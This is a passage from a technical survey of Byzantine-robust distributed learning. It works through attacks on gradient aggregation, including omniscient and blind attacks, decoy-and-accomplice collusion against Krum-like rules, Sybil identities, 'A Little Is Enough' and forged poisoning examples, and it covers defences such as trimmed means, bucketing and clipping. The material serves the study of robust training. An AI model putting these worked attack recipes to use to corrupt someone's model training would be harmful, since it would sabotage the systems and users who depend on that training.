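The average typically misses the attacker's target by $\sigma\sqrt{n-1}/n$, slightly less than $\sigma/\sqrt n$, the sampling error of an average of $n$ honest vectors. It is therefore about as close to that target as it would be to the true gradient if there were no attacker.

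An ordinary worker has only its own noisy gradient, $g+e_n$. Its guess is $\hat S=(n-1)(g+e_n)$, which multiplies its own error by $n-1$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{S-\hat S}{n}\right\|^2=\frac{(n-1)\sigma^2+(n-1)^2\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2 .$$

The miss is now close to $\sigma$, the error of a single worker's gradient, and it does not shrink as more workers join. The attacker can reduce it by computing its gradient on more data. With $n$ times the usual batch, the miss falls to about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

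The server's broadcasts are an easier source of information. Under plain averaging, the parameters change by $-\gamma$ times the average in each round. A worker that knows $n$ and $\gamma$ can recover the average from this change, multiply it by $n$ and subtract its own vector to get the sum of the others. In the earlier round with five honest workers, the parameters moved from (3, 2) to (2.9, 1.85) at a learning rate of 0.1. Worker 5 can deduce that the average was (1, 1.5) and the total was (5, 7.5). Subtracting its own vector, (1, 1.5), gives the exact sum of the other four, (4, 6). This sum is one round old, but it is a good guess for the next round if the gradient changes slowly. The calculation is harder if the server applies a more complicated update.

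The table gives the typical miss for the running example, with $\sigma^2=0.75$ and $g=(1,1.5)$, which has length 1.8.

| What the attacker knows | Its estimate $\hat S$ | Miss, 5 workers | Miss, 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every honest vector | $S$ | 0 | 0 |
| The true gradient | $(n-1)g$ | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Last round's honest sum, if $g$ has not changed | That sum | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Its own gradient | $(n-1)(g+e_n)$ | 0.77 | 0.87 |
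| No gradients at all | 0 | 1.48 | 1.80 |

Even the last row is accurate enough for a distant target. Suppose the worker again wants to move the parameters from (3, 3) to (10, −4) at a learning rate of 0.1, so $U=(-70,70)$. If it ignores the other workers and sends $5U=(-350,350)$, the average is (−69.2, 71.2) and the parameters land at (9.92, −4.12). The worker needs to know only the learning rate, the number of workers and the current parameters, which the server sends to every worker.

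A faulty worker needs even less information to reverse the expected average, since it can multiply its own gradient by a number below $-(n-1)$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) uses an attack of this kind, in which each faulty machine reports −5 times its own gradient, and calls it "omniscient", although it needs no information about the other machines. If all machines had data from one distribution, a plain average would keep 40% of the true gradient in expectation with a tenth of the machines faulty. With a fifth faulty, the expected average would be −20% of the true gradient, so training would move in the wrong direction.

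An attacker that only wants to spoil the training doesn't need to know anything about the gradients. It can send a vector of length $M$ in a random direction. On a bowl-shaped loss $\frac{L}{2}\|x\|^2$, this adds $L\gamma^2M^2/(2n^2)$ to the expected loss after one step, and the attacker can make $M$ as large as it likes. Xie and colleagues tested a similar attack on a network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits. They replaced 6 of 20 gradients with random vectors whose entries had a standard deviation of 200, and averaging failed. At their learning rate of 0.1, the noise in the average would typically move each parameter by about 2.4 per round, in a random direction.

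In gradient descent with a plain average, a Byzantine worker can change the sum directly through the message it sends. An attacker who corrupts the training data instead has a harder task, because they have to work through the learning algorithm. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* studies how much such an attacker can provably limit a learner without seeing its training set or knowing any parameter of the data distribution.

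### An attack that uses only the corrupted workers' data

Rules that discard outliers are harder to attack blindly, since a huge random vector is easy to exclude. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker can get past several of these rules without omniscience, by controlling some of the workers and seeing only their data. In their set-up, workers send trained parameters instead of gradients. The corrupted workers first train properly, and the attacker calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of their results for each parameter $j$. They all then report $\mu_j+z\sigma_j$.

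The attacker picks $z$ so that the false value stays within the spread of honest ones. With 24 corrupted workers out of 50, the attacker needs two honest workers beyond the false value to make that value the median. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker chooses $z=1.75$.

The main experiments used 51 workers, of which 12 were corrupted on MNIST and about a fifth on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR10 network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. A shift of one standard deviation cut its accuracy by 66% under Krum and 45% under a trimmed mean, which averages the values nearest the median of each coordinate. The cut was 52% under Bulyan, which combines these two rules, and only 28% under plain averaging. On MNIST, the corrupted workers shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations,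 but they made up only 24% of the workers, so the average moved by $1.5\times0.24=0.36$ standard deviations.

Averaging did better because the false values were small; the attacker's ignorance contributed little. Baruch and colleagues point out that the attacker could use one worker to send a large vector, in case the server uses a plain average, and the others to send the small shift.

The error formula helps explain why corrupted workers can mount the attack using only their own data. If $f$ workers pool their honest gradients to estimate the sum of the other $n-f$, they typically miss their target for a plain average by $\sigma\sqrt{(n-f)/(nf)}$. For 12 workers out of 51, that is about $0.25\,\sigma$, compared with $0.99\,\sigma$ for one worker alone. The attack also does not seem to need careful tuning. By Baruch and colleagues' formula, 12 corrupted workers out of 51 should shift their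 values by only about 0.6 standard deviations, but a shift of 1.5 still did damage on MNIST.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) objected that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 malicious workers were omniscient. If they were, the experiments would not support the claim that the attack works without omniscience. The reviewer also asked what a "representative portion" of the workers means, since the attack depends on controlling one. A dozen workers give a fair estimate of the mean if all the data comes from a single distribution, but the corrupted workers may not represent the rest if each worker has a different kind of data. In the published abstract, Baruch and colleagues still describe the attack as non-omniscient and report that less than 25% of the workers, acting together, can reduce accuracy by 50% on three image data sets.

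### Is omniscience realistic?

Xie and colleagues concede that knowing other workers' information "can be difficult in practice". A worker normally receives the parameters from the server and nothing from other workers, whose messages can also be encrypted. To use those messages, it would have to collect them all and still reply before the deadline. On this view, the omniscient attacker assumed in the 2017 papers would be very rare in practice.

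Researchers usually justify assuming an omniscient adversary by noting that nobody can verify what an attacker doesn't know. A guarantee that relies on secrecy fails when the secret leaks, and the designer may never find out. This is a good reason to prove theorems against such an adversary, but it doesn't settle which rule an engineer should use, because protection against the worst case may reduce accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the medoid, which is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others, withstood random vectors but failed against an attack that used the negative sum of all the honest gradients. The second attack also multiplied its vectors by $10^{20}$, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

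Partial knowledge can be enough against rules other than averaging. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) defines omniscience as the ability to spy on any server or honest worker, but its attack uses only the true gradient, multiplied by a negative number. For the attack on the coordinate-wise median in the paper's proof, the attacker needs to know only the sign of each entry of the gradient and roughly how far the honest values extend. If there is one fewer Byzantine worker than there are honest ones, the Byzantine workers can send extreme values on the opposite side of zero from the gradient, and the median becomes the honest value nearest to theirs. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 25, the expected median has the wrong sign wherever the gradient's entry is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations of the honest values.

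Full knowledge is still a common assumption. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) states this assumption in much the same words as the 2017 papers. In the main benchmark of *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), the adversary sees the current honest messages but does not test its own against the aggregation rule. In a separate experiment with 20 honest workers and five additional messages, it can also use feedback from the rule. This feedback adds nothing in theory, because an adversary that knows $F$ and all its inputs can calculate the output itself. But the adversary still has to search for a damaging vector, and most simulated attackers apply a fixed formula instead.

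Privacy limits what the adversary may know. Under differential privacy, participants add random noise to their messages so that nobody can infer much about any one person's data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that Byzantine participants who know the honest participants' random seeds can reconstruct and subtract this noise. A system that provides both privacy and Byzantine robustness therefore has to let the adversary see the noisy messages but keep the seeds secret.

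## Collusion and the number of faulty workers

Byzantine workers collude when a single joint plan determines all their vectors. Collusion gives them no advantage against a plain average, because their vectors affect the average only through their sum, and one worker can already supply any sum. Ten colluding workers could divide the same sum into ten shorter vectors, but this would help only if the server discarded long ones. Two attackers with different targets and no common plan would prevent each other from controlling the average exactly, but the average would still be useless.

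Collusion matters once the server compares the vectors with one another, because one faulty vector can then change how another one scores.

### A decoy and an accomplice

Blanchard and colleagues demonstrate this on a rule that looks like a sensible repair of the mean. Like the mean, it minimises the sum of squared distances to the vectors, but the server considers only points that some worker actually sent. For any candidate $z$, with $\bar V$ as the mean of all $n$ vectors,

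$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z-V_i\|^2 = n\,\|z-\bar V\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|V_i-\bar V\|^2 .$$

The last sum is the same for every candidate, so the server picks the received vector nearest the mean, which faulty workers can still move.

Suppose the gradient has a single entry and five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A lone attacker sends 100. The mean of the six values is 17.5, and the nearest received value is 1.2, so the server uses 1.2. The attacker can influence which honest value the server picks, but it cannot get its own value picked by choosing a different number. If it sends a value at distance $D$ from the honest mean, the overall mean moves by $D/6$. The honest value 1.0 is then $D/6$ from the overall mean, while the attacker's value is $5D/6$ from it.

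A second attacker, a decoy, now sends 595. The seven values add up to 700, so their mean is 100, which is the value the accomplice sends. The table gives the sum of squared distances for several candidates.

| Candidate | Attacker at 100 alone | Accomplice at 100, decoy at 595 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9,801.1 | 362,637.1 |
| 1.2 | **9,761.7** | 362,360.2 |
| 100 | 49,005.1 | **294,030.1** |
| 595 | – | 2,009,205.1 |

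The decoy has by far the worst total, so the server never picks it, and it serves only to shift the mean. To place the mean on an accomplice at $a$, it sends $(n-1)a-S$, where $S$ is the sum of the honest values. This is the formula from Lemma 1, with the accomplice counted among the other workers. In the example, though, any decoy value above about 249 leaves the accomplice nearest the mean, so the colluders can succeed with only a rough idea of the honest values.

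The trick depends on squaring the distances. With unsquared distances, the rule becomes the medoid, and the server would pick 1.1, the median of the seven values. Xie and colleagues tested the medoid but do not consider it Byzantine resilient in general.

Blanchard and colleagues considered a safe alternative that examines every group of $n-f$ vectors and keeps the group with the smallest diameter. With seven workers and $f=2$, there are 21 groups of five. The honest group has a diameter of 0.4, and every other group's diameter is above 99. But with 50 workers and $f=20$, there are about 47 trillion groups. For those 50 workers, Krum needs only the 1,225 distances between pairs, and it ignores remote vectors because each vector's score covers only its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors. In the example with the decoy, the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie with a score of 0.06, while the accomplice scores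 about 29,344. The server breaks the tie by choosing the worker with the smallest identifier.

Colluders can beat Krum too if there are too few workers. With five workers and $f=2$, Krum scores each gradient by its distance to only one neighbour. If both colluders send 100, each has a neighbour at distance zero and gets the best possible score, even though three of the five workers are honest. With seven workers, the fewest that Krum's condition $n>2f+2$ allows for $f=2$, Krum uses three neighbours, so a colluder's score must include its distance to at least two honest workers. Because of this condition, Blanchard and colleagues claim in the short version of their paper that Krum tolerates up to half the workers being faulty only "asymptotically". It can tolerate 2 faulty workers out of 7, or 48 out of 100.

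### Many identities with one owner

One person can run both the decoy and the accomplice on a single computer. The bound $f$ counts workers, but in an open system the server usually recognises a worker only by an account or a network connection. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many identities, and the server treats each as a separate worker. A single program can then choose all their vectors, so the attacker doesn't need to coordinate with anyone else.

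The extra identities also need little computing power. An honest worker has to process a batch of data in every round, while a Byzantine worker only has to send $d$ numbers, which it can copy or make up. Suppose 100 honest phones join training and an attacker registers 25 accounts from one computer. The attacker is one participant out of 101 but controls 20% of the workers. Another 75 accounts would raise that share to half.

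If the server averages gradients, an attacker has no reason to create multiple accounts, since one is enough to control the result. Extra accounts become useful when the server adopts a rule that tolerates only a limited fraction of faulty workers. That rule protects the model only if identities are hard to obtain, for instance because the operator owns all the machines, verifies each participant or asks for a deposit. A system like Agora, which accepts machines from anyone, needs such a barrier more than a data centre does. A data centre has a different weakness, since an intruder who takes over software shared by all its workers controls them all at once.

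### Why one half is the limit

Once half the workers may be faulty, no aggregation rule can guarantee a good result without further information. Let $n$ be even and $f=n/2$. Half of the workers, the plus camp, report gradients of $(x-1)^2$, so they send $2(x-1)$ whenever the server sends them $x$. The minus camp reports gradients of $(x+1)^2$ and sends $2(x+1)$. The server has two possible explanations:

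- The plus camp is honest. The best parameter is 1, and the minus camp invented its loss function.
- The minus camp is honest. The best parameter is −1, and the plus camp invented its loss function.

Under both explanations the server receives the same vectors in the first round, so a deterministic rule gives the same update. The same holds in every later round, and training ends at the same point $\hat x$. But

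$$|\hat x-1|+|\hat x+1|\;\geq\;2 ,$$

so under one of the explanations $\hat x$ is at least 1 away from the best parameter. If the camps use 1,000 and −1,000 instead, the error is at least 1,000, so no finite error bound can hold. The faulty camp needs no knowledge of the honest gradients for this. It simply follows the protocol with an invented loss.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) states the general result that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any finite accuracy when $f\geq n/2$. Randomizing the algorithm does not help. The right answer is 1 under one explanation of the workers' reports and −1 under the other, and no point is within 1/2 of both. The server's chances of ending within 1/2 of each answer therefore add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine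 Gradient Attacks* (2022) uses two opposing groups of workers in the same way to rule out even guarantees that hold only with high probability. If $n$ is odd, its proof sets one worker aside and splits the rest equally.

This argument fails when fewer than half the workers are faulty, because the honest workers then outnumber the faulty ones. If all honest workers send exactly the same gradient, the server can use the vector that the majority sent.

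The server can also break the tie with further information, such as a small set of clean data. It can use that data to compute a rough gradient itself and see which group of workers sent gradients close to it. Ruan and colleagues mention methods that score workers this way, but note that servers often have no such data. In federated learning, using clean examples that resemble the users' own data may also compromise the users' privacy.

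The limit for the generals was stricter. More than two thirds had to be loyal, because traitors could send conflicting messages to different generals, which a trusted server prevents. The stricter limit applies again when machines exchange gradients directly. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Peer-to-Peer Distributed Gradient-Descent* (2021) allows faulty machines to collude and to share inconsistent information. Liu and colleagues note that the machines can still use a Byzantine broadcast protocol to simulate a trusted server if $f<n/3$. Ten machines can then tolerate three faulty ones, compared with four under a real trusted server.

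### When honest workers disagree

An honest majority can determine the correct parameter only if its members agree. Suppose there are ten workers, with three in the plus camp, three in the minus camp, and four whose gradients are always zero because their data contain no information about $x$. Let $f=3$, so that either camp may be faulty. The best parameter for the seven honest workers is 1 if the minus camp is faulty and −1 if the plus camp is. The server receives the same vectors in both cases, and the four neutral workers, who are honest in both, don't help it tell them apart. Faulty workers can therefore defeat every aggregation rule when they make up 30% of the total.

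Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turn this weakness into a general limit. They assume that the honest gradients' average squared distance from their own mean is at most $G^2+B^2\|\bar g\|^2$, where $\bar g$ is that mean. The constant $B$ measures disagreement that grows with the gradient. No algorithm can then guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

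The limit is one half when $B=0$, one third when $B=1$, and one sixth when $B=2$. In the example with neutral workers, $G=0$ and $B^2=4/3$, so the limit is 3/10.

Even below the limit, heterogeneous data cause an error that more training cannot remove. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest vectors. Ruan and colleagues find that the error for such a rule is of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, which grows without bound as $\kappa B^2$ approaches 1. With the smallest possible $\kappa$, which is $f/(n-2f)$, $\kappa B^2$ reaches 1 when the fraction of faulty workers reaches the same limit, $1/(2+B^2)$.

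These are worst cases over all problems that fit the assumption. Allouah and colleagues confirmed by experiment that training can break down when well under half of the workers are Byzantine. But in one of their regression tasks, with three Byzantine workers and seven honest ones that each held a single, different data point, a form of the trimmed mean still worked against four well-studied attacks.

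### Faulty workers that change

Krum and the median rules use only the current round's vectors, so a given number of faulty workers does them the same harm whether or not the same workers are faulty in every round. Xie and colleagues explicitly allow the faulty workers to change between rounds. But because these rules ignore earlier rounds, colluders can add a small bias in every round and hide it within the ordinary noise of honest gradients.

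*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that ignoring which worker sent each gradient can prevent convergence. The proof compares two problems. In the first, every worker is honest, but rare examples in the data make the gradient $x-3.16$ one time in ten, and it is $x$ otherwise. The average gradient is $x-0.316$, so the best parameter is 0.316. In the second, every honest gradient is $x$ and the best parameter is 0, but Byzantine workers send $x-3.16$ about as often as the rare examples appeared in the first. A rule that ignores who sent each value cannot tell the two problems apart.

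A server that keeps records across rounds can distinguish faulty workers from honest ones that draw rare examples. If the set of faulty workers is fixed, the value $x-3.16$ keeps coming from the same few workers, while rare examples turn up at all of them. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, presents a method that uses such records and tolerates any fraction of Byzantine workers below one half on convex losses, even if they collude. Over $T$ rounds, an honest worker's average gradient should differ from the average true gradient by only about $1/\sqrt T$. The server excludes any worker whose average deviates too much, and it also checks each new vector against the others.

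A worker's record becomes misleading when the set of faulty workers changes. Suppose a passing fault makes a different one of ten workers send an enormous vector in each round. Only a tenth are faulty at any time, but exclusion is permanent, so Alistarh and colleagues' server would have excluded all ten after ten rounds. Subtler attackers could take turns sending the rare value, so that each one's record looked like an honest worker's with rare examples. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) cite a proof that convergence is impossible if the faulty workers change in every round, and say that it applies when the number of faulty workers is logarithmic in the number of rounds.

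They ask how many times the set of faulty workers can change before training fails. They argue that such changes are realistic because phones join and leave federated training, volunteers' machines fail intermittently, and a software update may introduce or remove a vulnerability. An attacker might also behave honestly for a while to avoid detection.

Their method, DynaBRO, reduces the bias while relying on little history. Workers usually compute gradients on small batches but occasionally use much larger ones. The server applies a robust rule to the gradients for each batch size and combines the outputs so that the bias is nearly as small as if every batch were very large. The history DynaBRO needs grows on average as $\log T$, compared with about $\sqrt T$ for the usual method, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients (momentum). An additional filter limits the damage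 when the set of faulty workers changes while the server is gathering a large batch.

If the faulty set changes in at most about $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ rounds (on the order of 100 changes in 10,000 rounds), DynaBRO nearly matches the best known convergence rate for a fixed set. With more changes, the guarantee weakens in proportion to their number. The guarantee for changing sets assumes that the noise in honest gradients never exceeds a fixed bound, which is a stronger assumption than the usual bound on its variance.

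### Corruption in different coordinates

Counting faulty workers makes sense only if the other workers' vectors arrive intact. To model attackers who alter data in transit, Xie and colleagues count corrupted numbers instead. If the workers' vectors are the rows of a table, up to $f$ entries in each column may be wrong, and the wrong entries can be in different rows in different columns.

Suppose five workers all compute the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and an attacker changes the first worker's first entry to 100, the second worker's second entry to 100, and so on. Every worker's vector is now corrupted, even though each coordinate position has only one bad entry across the five vectors.

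| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Mean | (20.8, 20.8, 20.8, 20.8, 20.8) |
| Geometric median | (20.8, 20.8, 20.8, 20.8, 20.8) |
| Krum | One of the five vectors, with a 100 in it |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |

The geometric median does no better than the mean because the five corrupted vectors are all equally far from one another, so the point with the smallest total distance to them is their mean. The coordinate-wise median needs only a majority of good entries in each column. Xie and colleagues prove that the same condition is enough for a rule that averages the $n-f$ values nearest the median in each column.

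### How to choose $f$

Liu and colleagues point out that the server generally cannot tell from the workers' vectors whether exactly $f$ workers are faulty or fewer, because a Byzantine worker may behave like an honest one. A worker that sends no vector is an exception, and their server removes it and lowers both $n$ and $f$ by one.

For accidental faults, an operator can estimate $f$ from failure records. Suppose each of 100 machines independently has a 1% chance of failing in any round. On average one machine fails per round, but more than five fail in about 0.05% of rounds. A run of 100,000 rounds would therefore exceed $f=5$ about 50 times, while the chance of ever exceeding $f=10$ is below 0.1%. This calculation assumes independent failures, so it doesn't apply if one bad software update can hit every machine, or if one person can register any number of accounts. In those cases $f$ is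 an assumption about the operator's security.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, examine what happens when the server's estimate $\hat f$ differs from the true $f$. If $\hat f$ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. If five honest workers send 0.8 to 1.2 as before and two faulty ones send 1,000 each, a trimmed mean with $\hat f=1$ drops only one value at each end and outputs about 201. With $\hat f=2$ it outputs 1.1.

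Overestimating the number of faulty workers also weakens the robustness guarantee. If a rule has to withstand up to $\hat f$ faulty workers when only $f$ are faulty, its robustness constant $\kappa$ cannot be smaller than $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. The table gives this minimum for 100 workers.

| Estimate $\hat f$ | No faulty workers | 10 faulty workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | No general guarantee |
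| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

Guarding against faulty workers therefore adds error even when no worker attacks. Chen, Zhang and Huang construct a rule whose $\kappa$ is at most 84 times the minimum, so the table is a better guide to how this error grows than to its size under any particular rule.

The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median need no estimate of $f$, but they are always nearly as conservative as a rule designed for the worst case. When all 100 workers are honest, their constants are 1 and 0.96, about the minimum for a rule designed to withstand 49 faulty workers. Dorfman and colleagues adjust the learning rate during training so that they don't need to know the fraction of faulty workers, but they still assume that this fraction is below one half.

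## When averaging fails and when it holds up

The first experiments showed that guarding against Byzantine workers can make training worse when there are none. Blanchard and colleagues added these experiments to the December 2017 version of their paper. They used two small data sets: Spambase, with 4,601 emails to sort into spam and ordinary mail, and the MNIST digits, with 60,000 images. Each honest worker computed its gradient on a mini-batch of only three examples. The Byzantine workers sent random vectors in some tests and mounted an omniscient attack in others. When a third of the workers were Byzantine, averaging failed and Krum kept training the model, but when none were, averaging did much better than Krum.

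Later tests found that averaging fails with far fewer faulty workers. In *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), a single attacker was devastating to plain averaging, while a median-based rule stayed accurate under attack but converged very slowly. *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, an undated online ranking, lists each rule's worst accuracy on MNIST across a set of attacks, but it is a personal project and therefore weak evidence. Plain averaging fell to 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten digits, while Krum never fell below 90.9%. A variant of Krum did slightly worse than averaging, falling to 9.6% under an attack designed against Krum.

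### The reviewers' objection

In the public NIPS reviews of Blanchard and colleagues' paper, one reviewer voted against it because of the results of the test without faults. The reviewer wrote that Krum "severely undermines the model accuracy if there is no attack" and concluded that a sensible user would choose it only when certain that at least a third of the machines would be faulty. The reviewer expected averaging to remain very competitive at realistic failure rates. Another reviewer asked how large the loss of accuracy could get and whether it had any limit.

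The figure of one third comes from the design of the experiment, though. By Lemma 1, one Byzantine worker is enough to make averaging fail, and random vectors from one worker do nearly as much harm as those from several. In Xie and colleagues' test, six random vectors among 20 moved each parameter by about 2.4 per round. Independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of senders, so a single worker sending random vectors would still move each parameter by about 1.

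The rest of the objection is sound, at least for Krum. With 20 workers and mini-batches of three, an average uses 60 examples per round, while Krum uses only the three from the worker it selects. Krum would need mini-batches of roughly 60, and so 20 times as much computation, to match the average's noise level. Blanchard and colleagues note that larger mini-batches make honest gradients deviate less, but by this calculation the increase would cancel the whole benefit of having 20 machines.

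A second reviewer worried that the comparison of mini-batch sizes stopped too early in training, at round 500. With mini-batches of 100, one worker has processed 50,000 examples by then, less than one pass through MNIST. That is the right count for Krum, which uses one worker's gradient per round, but averaging the gradients of 20 workers would have used a million examples. The reviewer also asked for larger models and data sets, since one machine could easily handle the ones in the paper.

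A better answer to the objection is Multi-Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues also tested. It averages several of the vectors that Krum ranks best, which recovers most of the noise reduction. If it keeps 14 of 20 vectors, it uses 42 examples per round instead of three. The second reviewer objected that the experiment set the number of vectors kept to $n-f$, which requires the server to know the number of faulty workers, but Krum needs that number too. When Xie and colleagues ran several rules on MNIST without any faults, the geometric median and Multi-Krum performed just like the mean, while Krum and the medoid were the slowest. According to Bareilles and colleagues, practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum for its better results, although it had no proof of robustness until their own in 2026, more than eight years after Krum had one.

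The reviewer who voted against the paper also argued that few users needed distributed training, because a modest workstation could train on millions of examples. That argument is much weaker now that models have billions of parameters. But the reviewer was right that large networks also need to split the calculation for a single example across machines. Krum does not help with this, because it compares gradients that different machines computed for the same parameters.

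### Robust rules with nobody attacking

Xie and colleagues' test without faults is a favourable case for robust rules, since it does not deliberately give the workers different kinds of data. Robust rules can lose much more accuracy when the data is heterogeneous. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared aggregation rules with no attackers present, using CIFAR10 photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 clients.

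| Rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Average | 86.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 |
| Average of clipped vectors | 86.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 |
| Geometric median | 84.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2 |
| Bulyan | 81.1 |
| Krum | 46.9 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how likely an attack must be before a robust rule is worth using. Suppose an attack would reduce an averaged model to guessing, at 10% accuracy, but leave the robust rule's accuracy unchanged. An operator who cares only about expected accuracy should switch from averaging to Multi-Krum if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.4/76.6, or about 0.5%. For Krum, the chance would have to exceed 39.7/76.6, or about 52%. The reviewer's verdict on Krum was therefore reasonable, but it does not apply to all robust rules. An operator who notices the damage and can restart from a saved copy has less reason to use either rule.

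The cause is the same as in the earlier example of the four cost functions, where nobody could tell an honest machine with unusual data from a faulty one. Suppose three of five honest workers have the gradient $x$ and the other two have $x-5$. Averaging ends at $x=2$, where the average loss is lowest, while the median and Krum both end at $x=0$ and ignore the two workers with gradient $x-5$. More training does not close this gap, because the gap does not come from noise.

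*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) reports this failure for the aggregation rules of the time, which did not converge on heterogeneous data even without Byzantine workers. It also proposes an attack, called mimic, in which the faulty workers copy an honest one. Suppose that three honest workers now have the gradient $x-5$ and two have $x$. With only these five workers, descent using the median ends at $x=5$. If two Byzantine workers join and copy a worker that sends $x$, four of the seven vectors are $x$, and descent using the median ends at 0 instead. The best point for the honest workers is 3, and a plain average of all seven vectors ends at about 2.1, closer than either median result. Every vector the server receives matches some honest worker's gradient, so the server has no false vectors to filter out.

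The paper's remedy, bucketing, randomly divides the vectors into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. These differ less from one another than the original vectors did, so the rule is less likely to discard an honest worker's unusual contribution. But a single Byzantine vector corrupts the average of its group. With groups of two, the share of bad inputs can double, so the server can tolerate fewer faulty workers.

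### Clipping every vector

In the CIFAR10 test, the average of clipped vectors did as well as the plain average. Clipping shortens any vector longer than a chosen limit $C$ to length $C$ and leaves its direction alone:

$$\mathrm{clip}(V)=V\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|V\|}\right).$$

The server then averages the clipped vectors. This removes the premise of Lemma 1 that a faulty worker can send a vector of any length, and it puts a simple bound on the damage. Let $V_i$ be the vector that worker $i$ would have sent if it were honest, and $B_i$ the vector that it actually sends if it is one of the $f$ faulty workers. The honest workers contribute the same to the average either way, so their terms cancel when we compare the two averages:

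$$\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{faulty}}\big(\mathrm{clip}(B_i)-\mathrm{clip}(V_i)\big)\right\|\;\leq\;\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{faulty}}\big(\|\mathrm{clip}(B_i)\|+\|\mathrm{clip}(V_i)\|\big)\;\leq\;\frac{2fC}{n}.$$

The average reaches this bound only if the vectors that the faulty workers would have sent honestly all have length $C$ and point in the same direction, and each faulty worker sends the exact opposite of its honest vector.

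In the running example with five workers, the longest honest vector has length 2.24, so a limit of $C=2.5$ changes none of the honest vectors. The limit shortens the faulty worker's vector (−9, −13.5), which reversed the plain average, to about (−1.39, −2.08). The average is then (0.52, 0.78), which points in the same direction as the honest mean (1, 1.5) and is about half as long. The attack that moved the parameters from (3, 3) to (10, −4) has even less effect. The limit shortens its vector (−354, 344) to (−1.79, 1.74), and the parameters end the round at about (2.96, 2.85).

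With clipping, adding honest workers also helps, although it does not protect a plain average. When $C=2.5$, one faulty worker can shift the clipped average by at most 1 if there are five workers in total, and by at most 0.005 if there are a thousand.

The bound says nothing about direction, however, and honest gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum. The faulty workers can stop or reverse the average once the honest mean is no longer than

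$$\frac{fC}{n-f}.$$

This length is 0.625 with one faulty worker among five, and about 0.28 with 100 among a thousand. For a bowl-shaped loss $\frac{\mu}{2}\|x-x^*\|^2$, the gradient's length is $\mu$ times the distance to the best parameters $x^*$, so the faulty workers can hold the model at a distance of $fC/((n-f)\mu)$ from $x^*$. Lowering $C$ shrinks this distance, but a low limit also shortens honest vectors, especially the unusually long ones, which may come from workers whose data the model has not yet learned.

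Clipping also does not give an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule. If the four honest workers all send (1, 1.5), such a rule must output exactly (1, 1.5) because the honest vectors are identical, but the clipped average still moves when the fifth worker attacks. A server that uses secure aggregation also cannot clip the vectors individually.

### Poisoned data

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, and the worker then computes its gradient correctly. This looks like a much weaker fault than sending an arbitrary vector. A Byzantine worker can always imitate a poisoned one by training on bad data, but it is not obvious that bad data can make a correct worker produce any vector the attacker wants.

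How much weaker it is depends on the loss. In linear regression with one example, the model predicts $a\cdot x$ from an input vector $a$ and parameters $x$, and the loss $\frac12(a\cdot x-b)^2$ compares this prediction with a target number $b$. The gradient is $(a\cdot x-b)\,a$. An attacker who wants it to equal a vector $v$ can take $a=v$ and $b=v\cdot x-1$, which makes the bracket equal to 1. At $x=(3,3)$, for instance, the input (−354, 344) with the target −31 produces the gradient (−354, 344), which the Byzantine worker sent to move the parameters to (10, −4).

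The forged example works only at $x=(3,3)$. One round later the parameters are at (10, −4), and the same example produces a gradient nearly 4,900 times as long, which throws the parameters off again. An attacker who can replace the data in every round can do anything a Byzantine worker can do in this model. An attacker who must fix the data in advance can still ruin the training, but cannot easily control where the parameters go.

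Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues address this second case in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They study personalised federated learning, in which each user $i$ has a local model $\theta_i$ and all users share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal L_i(\theta_i,\mathcal D_i)+\sum_i\mathcal R(\rho,\theta_i),$$

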